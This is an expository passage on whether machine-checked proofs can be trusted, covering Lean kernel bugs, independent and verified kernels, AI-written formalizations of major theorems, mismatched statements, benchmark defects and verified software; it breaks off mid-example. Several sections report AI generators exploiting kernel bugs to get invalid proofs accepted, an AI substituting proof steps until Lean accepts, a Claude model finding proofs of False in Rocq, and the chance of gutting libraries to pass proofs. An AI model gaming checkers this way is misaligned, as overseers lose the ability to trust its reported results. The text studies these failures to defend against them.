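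Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an error in one of Lean's low-level functions for extracting parts of strings, which the security company found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. A proof that uses compiled evaluation could exploit the error, and Lean 4.33.1 displayed a few lines as a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel itself had no bug, but it accepted the result of a calculation that it did not perform. The release notes for the next version list two repairs to this function, one for a memory error and one for a mismatch between its compiled behaviour and its definition in the logic.

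This record gives little reason to doubt Mathlib or other work by people trying to prove true theorems. The three errors repaired in September all require deliberately crafted input, and the Lean Language Reference says they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for a project that only processes its own code. The record is a much more serious concern for people who want to accept machine-written proofs without inspecting them. A small kernel is meant to protect them against arbitrary generators, but in 2026 several generators produced invalid proofs that one such kernel accepted.

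### How independent two kernels are

If two kernels each wrongly accepted one proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong proof about once in a trillion. This is the usual argument for adding a second kernel, and it is reasonable for accidental errors. It doesn't apply to a generator that searches for errors. Such a generator needs to find one bug in each kernel and a way to put both into the same proof, as in the Collatz disproof, so the work required is closer to the sum of the two searches than to their product.

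The bugs of 2026 make it possible to compare the checkers case by case:

| Error in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| parts dropped from nested types | did not have it, but an older version accepted the exploit through its own bug | had the same bug |
| the six mistakes from OpenAI's first search | caught them all | not stated |
| chained answers about equality | caught both exploits | not stated |
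| undecided terms treated as data | accepted the false proof too | believed not to have the bug |
| overflowing counter in the runtime | unaffected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime | not stated, but it does use Lean's runtime |

Nanoda would have stopped most of these attacks, and the version current on 25 July would have rejected the Collatz disproof. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided people keep both kernels up to date. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily.

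The fourth row is the most troubling because nanoda and the official kernel failed on the same false proof, which didn't need to combine two unrelated errors. Bailey wrote nanoda separately in another language, but both programs implement the same complicated rules, and two programmers can mishandle the same rare case. Lean4lean's dependence is more predictable, since its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code and inherited the bug. Yet lean4lean seems to be the kernel that would have helped in the fourth row, so a less independent kernel can still be worth running.

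The Lean Kernel Arena gives further evidence that errors cluster. By late November 2026 its tests included 97 invalid proofs. Of the 36 listed checkers, 27 accepted none of them and nine accepted between one and six. Six checkers, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns the calculation rules of nested types. Some of the six are variants of each other, but judging by their names they come from four projects. Writing a kernel in a different language protects it from bugs in the first language's compiler, but not from a programmer's misunderstanding of nested types.

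The 27 clean results are encouraging but limited evidence that the checkers are correct. The arena collects known ways of fooling a kernel, including the Collatz exploit, and developers can download the tests and fix whatever fails. A perfect score shows that a checker has none of the bugs covered by the tests. *Kernel Arena Update* (Breitner, 2026) described the arena in February, when its three complete checkers also passed every test, although not all at the same time. One of them, the official kernel, still had the bugs that people found that summer, except any introduced later.

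### Proving that a checker is correct

A proof that a checker is correct covers all inputs, including those nobody has thought to try. Developers have produced several *verified kernels*, whose proofs differ in two ways. A proof may show only that the program follows the rules of its logic, or also that those rules never lead to a contradiction. It may be about the algorithm, the source code or the machine code that runs.

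In 2006 Harrison formalized HOL Light's logic and kernel inside HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent system of this strength from proving its own consistency, so Harrison proved two related results instead. Ordinary HOL Light can prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists. HOL Light with an added axiom that provides a much larger infinite set can prove the consistency of the ordinary version. Harrison left out the rules for making definitions, where the original HOL had an error.

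Kumar and colleagues later included those rules. According to Nipkow and Roßkopf, Kumar's group proved the logic sound and produced a kernel verified down to machine language. Candle, released in 2022, develops this work into a working counterpart of HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a version of the programming language ML whose compiler has also been proved correct. The proof for Candle therefore covers the machine code, so a reader doesn't have to trust an unverified compiler to translate the kernel correctly.

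Jared Davis's Milawa, a prover in the tradition of ACL2, starts with a simple checker that accepts only the most basic steps. This checker verifies a proof that anything a second, more powerful checker accepts could also be proved with the first. The system then switches to the second checker, which verifies the same kind of proof about a third, and so on. Each new checker allows shorter proofs. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4, another proof assistant, that Milawa is sound, and their proof covers the machine code of the Lisp system that runs it.

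In the MetaCoq project, Sozeau and colleagues wrote a type checker for Rocq in Rocq itself and proved it correct there. The proof shows that the checker follows a formal specification of Rocq's logic, assuming that calculations on well-typed terms always stop. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents Rocq from proving it. The proof also leaves out some of Rocq's features, and it doesn't repair the kernel that most people use.

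Nipkow and Roßkopf made the same kind of choice for Isabelle. They wrote down Isabelle's basic logic as the program implements it, because earlier accounts on paper left out features added since, such as type classes, which restrict what a type variable can stand for. They then proved that every theorem their checker accepts is provable in that logic. They did not try to prove the logic consistent. The checker is inefficient and had handled only moderately sized collections of proofs when they published.

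Mario Carneiro began lean4lean for the same purpose. He acknowledges that an independent checker for Lean would be better in another language, but argues that people can prove things about a kernel written in Lean, since Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. He reports finding a soundness bug during the work, which the developers have since fixed.

The lean4lean proof was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. Its consistency argument did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expects that anyone completing that part would have found the bug, because the proof could not have been completed with the faulty code. The case is a good argument for verifying checkers, but it also shows the risk of relying on partial verification, since people tend to leave the hardest parts of a proof for last.

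### A verified kernel for Lean

In October 2026 Lean gained con-leche, a kernel with a complete consistency proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner at Lean FRO. Here the generator also wrote the checker, but readers still need to trust only whatever checked the proof.

The theorem is that every environment (a table of definitions and theorems) that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. Each statement is also a type, and its set has one member if the statement is true and none if it is false. A proof of False would be a term of type False, so the model would have to assign it a member of the empty set. No such member exists, so con-leche cannot accept an environment that contains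 a proof of False.

This is a stronger claim than "con-leche follows Lean's rules". It would hold even if the programmers had misread the rules, as long as what they programmed still has a model. It also means that nobody has to find every dangerous case in advance. If con-leche had a mistake like the dropped parts of nested types, the clash of names or the chained answers about equality, and the mistake let it accept a proof of False, the proof about con-leche would have failed at some step.

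The model follows one that Carneiro had worked out for Lean's type theory. Lean sorts types into an infinite series of levels, each containing the one below, and the model uses a larger collection of sets for each successive level. Providing these collections requires ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus axioms for infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones using the operations of ordinary set theory. Lean's logic and this extended set theory are *equiconsistent*, meaning that a contradiction in either would give one in the other. Con-leche's theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, and because of Gödel's limit, an assumption of this kind can't be removed from within Lean.

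A program that rejected everything would satisfy the same theorem, but con-leche also accepts real proofs, including all of Mathlib. De Moura reports that con-leche checks Mathlib with 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, taking about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads. By late November, according to the Lean Kernel Arena, it needed 17.0 minutes of processor time, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. It gives no wrong answers on the arena's tests, but it declines nine of them. Six of those nine are valid proofs, including an entire library of 863 megabytes. Con-leche is therefore incomplete, but declining a valid proof is safer than accepting an invalid one.

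The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, although con-leche was written partly in response to bugs in that kernel. A false proof about con-leche would have to exploit such a bug, and rechecking the proof with other kernels could expose it. The arena includes con-leche's own development among its tests, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it. Con-leche accepts it too, but this adds little evidence because a faulty checker could accept a faulty proof about itself.

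### What the verified kernels leave open

The proof covers con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the compiled code together with Lean's runtime, and neither of those has been proved correct. September's counter overflow was a bug in these unproved parts. The kirancodes.me article *who watches the watchers* describes another. When a program asked to read the largest possible number of bytes from a file, Lean's runtime added the size of a short header, the sum overflowed, and the runtime allocated only 23 bytes for the data. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and no theorem about a program written in Lean would have ruled it out.

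Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, is meant to address this gap. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. When run, con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime and con-ron depends on Rust's, so an error in either language's compiler or runtime could affect only one of the checkers. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both have the same bug, so agreement between them gives strong protection against such errors.

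The agreement doesn't protect against a mistake in the consistency theorem, because both kernels depend on it. Here is what a user of either one still has to trust:

| Item | con-leche | con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory | consistency of ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals | the same |
| Specification | the formal meaning of "accepts" and "has a model" | the same, plus the statement that the Rust program follows con-leche's algorithm |
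| Check of the proofs | Lean's official kernel, with support from others | the same |
| Link between proof and program | none needed, since the program is in Lean | Aeneas, which gives the Rust code a meaning in Lean |
| Compiler and runtime | Lean's, including its library for large numbers | Rust's |
| Operating system and hardware | stay | stay |

Unlike the list for an ordinary kernel, this one does not include the kernel's own source code. Most of the errors from July to September were in that code, so removing it from the list is a gain even though the list is no shorter.

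The user must also be looking at the right statement. If the display shows one formula while the kernel holds another, a correct check of a correct proof still misleads the user. Nipkow and Roßkopf mention HOL Zero, a small prover that Mark Adams designed not to misrepresent formulas when it reads or prints them. Comparator helps by comparing a reference statement with the proved one inside Lean, but a person must have written the reference statement correctly.

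Correctness proofs also have to be maintained as checkers change. Arthur Adjedj is working through a plan to renovate the official kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof each time. This takes work, but a change that breaks consistency should stop the proof from going through. In October, de Moura expected the lean4lean proof to be complete within a few months as well. Lean4lean is a poor independent check because it closely resembles the official kernel, but that resemblance would make a proof about it better evidence about the kernel that nearly everyone uses.

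Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. The option `--paranoid` also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory system, which is meant to stop the program when memory is corrupted instead of letting it give a wrong answer. With this option, an attacker would need a single false proof that all of these checkers accept, including two kernels with a consistency proof.

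Size is the main obstacle to rechecking every machine-written proof with external kernels. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and the repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has over 50 million. Some people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to developments of this size, and that it will need compact binary files and the ability to recheck only what has changed.

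## Case reports from AI-written mathematics: does the checked statement say what was meant?

Mathematicians turned to proof assistants partly because some proofs had become too long for anyone to check by reading. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations, too many to check by hand, and had a computer check them. A simpler proof in 1997 also depended on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof that Coq's kernel checked in full, so readers no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem.

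The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that the referees worked on it for years and were still only "99% certain", because they couldn't check all the computations. Hales started a project in 2003 to formalize the whole proof, and the team finished in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

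People wrote those formal proofs by hand, including the definitions and the final statement. In 2026 AI models took over much of this work, so a kernel may now accept a theorem whose statement no person has studied. The kernel bugs of that summer mostly required deliberately crafted input, but a wrong statement can be written by accident.

### Proofs of millions of lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof, which contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

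Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already leading a five-year project to formalize the theorem, tested the code for Anthropic. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib and passed comparator, the tool that matches a finished proof against a reference statement. The new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and others' earlier work covers the smaller ones. Readers don't have to check that these parts fit together, because the kernel has checked the final theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right, and he thinks people can learn almost nothing new about the mathematics from the formalization, but a lot about what AI can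 now formalize.

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder case, because no referee had ever read the whole proof. A *group* is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many small errors in the published articles, and 34 problems that were more noteworthy. One was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved in a different way in *The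 Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

OpenAI's October release was different because it consisted mainly of new results. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, but that is too few to show that including the code helps prevent such errors.

Readers still have to study the statement and its definitions. The amount of code this involves varies enormously, as Buzzard's examples in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrate:

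| Theorem | Lines in the Lean proof | Lines needed to state it, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | one or two |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million | none, since Mathlib already states it |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | about 5,600 of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry | statement only | over 10,000 |

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

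Suppose a user writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

`∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but the mistake is easy to miss. Buzzard, who gives essentially this example, points out that Lean compiles the definition anyway. The user should have required a, b and c to be positive.

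This mistake would be discovered when someone tried to prove the statement, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false one. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the user had required a, b and c to be odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd, so they could never be equal, and a generator could prove the statement in a few lines. The kernel would accept the proof, and the result could still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`, because the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's name fits its statement.

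The same reasoning helps in judging the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement is in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described a different group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and could not be proved.

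But a list with an extra, wrong entry would still contain every finite simple group. If a definition were accidentally broad enough to cover all of them, the theorem would be trivial. The 43.1 million lines make that extreme case unlikely, since agents looking for any acceptable proof would probably have found a much shorter one, but they don't rule out a smaller error of the same kind.

A repository can also contain a correct proof of a statement that isn't the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, so it made no false claim, but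 a reader who hears that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily be misled. The count doesn't show that the other 252 or so theorems match their papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures among them, but nobody had systematically checked.

### Four questions about a Lean repository

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before relying on AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Levent Alpöge's proof:

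1. **Does the Lean statement match the intended theorem?** Alpöge's proof uses the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined.
2. **Does the code compile?** It does, and people who compiled it on different machines obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A repository could contain the right definition but prove a theorem about a slightly different one. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof matches it.
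4. **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels accepted an exported copy of it.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build has to include the file with the main theorem, because a project can compile without errors if it never processes the faulty file. The proof should also use only Lean's standard axioms.

Deciding whether the checked statement means what was intended takes the most judgement, even when the definition is short. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2. The definition in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) covers every complex number where the function is zero, except 1 and the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on.

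In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produces one there that nobody chose. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the Lean statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the actual problem. Fukui reports that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed the value is about −0.98, so the early version was harmless, though the current one excludes 1 anyway.

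Even this short statement depends on a lot of other code. Sutherland's file stating Alpöge's five main theorems contains 51,692 declarations when exported with all its dependencies, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. Nobody rereads 51,692 declarations for each new theorem, so readers rely on the people who wrote Mathlib and have used its definitions in thousands of other proofs.

### A correct statement with a different proof

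A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't establish that a paper's written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example, using the fact that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1); at x = 0 the expression is 1, but the wrong factors give −1. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

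Such substitutions are likely whenever an AI agent revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean rejects faulty steps, but it doesn't stop the agent from replacing a sound step with one that is easier to formalize.

Bastounis and colleagues found substitutions of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement came with a paper and a Lean proof, which OpenAI described as a formalization of the paper's results.

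One difference is in a lemma about solving an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Both arguments split F into waves and bound the size of each wave in the solution:

1. Solving the equation can make a wave of frequency k larger by a factor of up to about 1 + |k|.
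2. Each extra derivative of F that has a bound makes the bound on that wave smaller by about the same factor.
3. With four extra derivatives, the paper is left with terms of about 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, their sum over all frequencies is finite, which gives the bound.
4. The Lean proof uses five extra derivatives and is left with fourth powers, whose sum is also finite.

The Lean lemma is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F. In another case, the paper bounds an effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between two flows. The Lean version also uses how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and it proves its bound by a different method.

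Lean has checked the final theorem, so neither difference casts doubt on it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the lemmas as written in OpenAI's paper still need ordinary peer review, though they don't claim that the paper contains an error. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in other work can't rely on the Lean code, because it proves only the version with m + 5.

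They go further and write that a correct formal proof is no evidence that the written one is correct. That is too strong when the two proofs follow the same steps, but someone has to compare them to find out whether they do. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two differences in just over three minutes when asked to look for them, although Bastounis and colleagues describe checking such findings by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid this work, because someone would have to check the translation too.

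Formalization can expose errors in written proofs if people record where the formal version had to depart from them, as Axiom did for simple groups. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a 60-page paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The last step failed in Lean. The paper had assumed that a polynomial that isn't a perfect square never takes square values, but t² + 1, for example, isn't a perfect square and equals 1 when t = 0. Lean accepted only the theorem that no such magic square exists *if* a further claim holds, and Fukui had no proof of that claim. Readers therefore have to check a theorem's hypotheses as well as its conclusion.

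*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tests the steps of written proofs directly. Its tool, PISTIS, found 33 missing assumptions, 2 wrong citations and 17 other gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* and their translations. In an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles, it also refuted the claim that a certain angle was a right angle.

### Defects in benchmarks

Case reports show what can go wrong but not how often. The closest thing to a measurement of frequency comes from benchmarks, the collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings. In 398 cases a program could prove the defect, for example by giving a counterexample or deriving a contradiction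 from the hypotheses.

One problem asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The original text gives them as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u is y − 2x, but x and u should be swapped. The Lean version also leaves out the definition of u. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 refute the Lean version, because they satisfy the equation but turn the conclusion into 0 = 1.

Other defects make problems too easy. One Lean version requires a proof of an inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal. Another had contradictory hypotheses, so any conclusion followed. Some statements change meaning because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 as 0.

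These figures don't give an error rate, because many of the 4,833 findings are only warnings, some are false alarms, and the 13 versions share many problems. Benchmarks also differ from finished repositories in that they usually contain statements without proofs. False statements can therefore stay in a benchmark for years and lower provers' scores, while statements that are too weak raise them. A finished proof rules out a false statement but not one that is too weak.

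Sometimes the source isn't precise enough to translate. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalized a large part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample performs on new data. People planned the proofs and AI agents filled in the steps. This exposed unstated assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. In such cases a word-for-word translation may be false, and someone has to decide which condition the textbook's author meant to include.

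### Ways to check a statement

Human review is unavoidable, but authors can make it easier. AI agents found the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) and wrote both the text and the Lean code. The paper's author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The repository lists the Lean code for each numbered result and notes where the Lean version differs in form from the text, so a reviewer can compare the statements one at a time without searching the repository.

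Reviewers make mistakes too, even in simple cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize one benchmark's Lean version of a textbook exercise because it omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean version is more general than the textbook's and still true.

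Trusted libraries reduce the work of review, because experts can examine a definition once and everyone can then use it. This worked well for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement people had settled long before anyone had a proof. But Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups and some of the concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, and new research often introduces its own definitions.

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes what can happen when AI-written libraries grow faster than people can review them. The Moonshine conjecture, now a theorem, links the largest sporadic group to functions from number theory, and Guu's project connects its formalization to that of the simple groups. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for definitions that people build on before anyone has checked their meaning. The code may still compile while its users lose track of which mathematical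 claims they can rely on.

Test cases can expose a wrong definition without anyone judging the whole text. One test of a group's definition is to prove that the group has the right number of elements. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) does this for eight infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and also proves that they are simple. But two different simple groups can have the same number of elements, and counting would then not reveal that one had been confused with the other. Höhn distinguishes two families with this problem by comparing how their elements of order two, the symmetries that undo themselves, fall into classes.

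Known consequences of a theorem can also serve as tests. Fukui reports that Sutherland connected the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to two inequalities about whole numbers, which earlier mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Readers can understand these inequalities without knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function.

Two independent formalizations allow a stronger comparison. If two teams define the same group separately, someone can try to prove in Lean that the definitions agree, and the kernel can check that proof. An error would then go unnoticed only if both teams had made it. Someone could check Axiom's definitions against Höhn's constructions in this way, although Höhn's don't cover the Monster, the largest sporadic group. 韩 reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) that by August 2026 a Chinese team had also formalized four theorems on the way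 to the classification. The team's system includes a separate review stage and stops to ask a person about doubtful cases.

As with independent kernels, the two teams could make the same mistake, especially if they use the same AI model or work from the same ambiguous textbook. Their agreement is more convincing if they started from different sources, or if one team wrote its definitions before the other's proof existed.

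Teams also need to repeat some of these checks when a library changes. An early benchmark problem about "perfect sets" spelled out the definition because Mathlib had none, and a later version uses the one Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent. If a team requires such a proof before each change of definition, the kernel can confirm that the meaning has stayed the same, provided that a person checked the original definition.

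## Studies of verified software in use

A theorem about software, unlike one in pure mathematics, has to match a physical machine that also runs unverified code. Since the late 2000s, engineers have verified several substantial programs, and testers have then tried to break them. The testers' reports show which kinds of error can remain in verified software.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to the hardware. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, using Isabelle. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the effort at roughly two person-years to build seL4 and twenty to verify it. The theorem is that the C code behaves as its specification requires. For some processors, automatic tools extend this to the compiled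 code, so readers don't have to trust the compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that the theorem depends on. The main ones are:

- The hardware works as specified.
- The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the system into the right initial state.
- The processor's caches and address-translation hardware don't affect how seL4 behaves.
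- No device that writes directly to memory, such as a disk controller, overwrites seL4.

seL4's developers also assume that the memory the kernel itself uses behaves normally, and they justify this assumption by proving a set of conditions. Isabelle doesn't check that the set is complete, and the developers admit that "you have to trust us" that it is. They have also proved that secrets do not leak from one program to another, but the proof covers only the channels in their system model. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

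The developers think their assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than an error in Isabelle. Tests of other verified programs support them.

### Bugs around verified code

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests of C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each random program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs.

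One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy had verified in Rocq. According to kirancodes.me, it had bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Yang and colleagues also found an error in CompCert's description of PowerPC processors. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on an instruction field, so the compiler could produce a number too large for the field. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the result.

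CompCert's theorem covers only the middle of the compilation. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the covered part starts after the compiler has parsed the C program and worked out its types, and ends with a data structure that represents assembly code. The theorem does not cover printing that code, assembling it or linking it with other code.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no errors in the verified protocols.

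AI agents can now run this kind of test in less than a day. In an April 2026 experiment reported on kirancodes.me, Claude received the code of lean-zip, the Lean-verified compression program, with the theorems removed so that Claude wouldn't give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

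It did find the overflow in Lean's runtime, and it also found a way to crash lean-zip. The bug was in the archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser read the size of the compressed data from the ZIP file's header and requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes was enough to crash the program.

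The theorem about lean-zip covers inputs that no fuzzer will try, but it assumes that the runtime works. Fuzzing tests the program and the runtime together, so it can reveal that this assumption is false.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Engineers usually need a specification before they can prove anything about a program. Few software projects have one, but many have fuzz tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that used these tests as specifications. In the project, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

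A *fuzz harness* is a short function that takes a block of bytes and passes it to a library. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs such harnesses on random inputs and reports crashes. Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these entry points into theorems:

1. They compiled the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, the compiler added checks that stop the program when it accesses memory illegally or does something the language leaves undefined. Errors that might otherwise go unnoticed therefore became crashes.
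2. They combined the program's machine code with a formal description of RISC-V and of a Linux process. From these, software generated the theorem automatically: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, every response the modelled operating system can give and every memory layout, the program ends normally.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it changed the library. The software then generated a new theorem for the changed program, and Claude had to prove that one.

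A proof that a harness never crashes can establish more than the absence of memory errors. Some harnesses are written to compress the input, decompress it and crash if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never crashes also proves that decompression restores the data.

In the fourth step, Claude could have cheated by changing a library to do nothing, so that the library couldn't crash. Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and audited every change.

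The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The work exposed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published description of the format, a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash.

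The trusted base consists of the theorem statements, the model of the processor and operating system, Rocq, and everything Rocq runs on. Rocq deserves more attention here than Isabelle does for seL4, because Claude was under pressure to get proofs accepted and an earlier Claude model had already found seven proofs of False in Rocq.

### What the harnesses leave out

A fuzz harness usually calls a library in one fixed way, and the theorem covers only that way. Lim and colleagues constructed an example to show what it can miss. Their small library has functions to open a block of data, read from it in pieces, and close it. A read should never return more bytes than remain, but the faulty code compares the request with the *total* size of the data. Suppose a program reads 40 bytes twice from a block of 64:

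1. The first read starts at position 0 and correctly copies 40 bytes.
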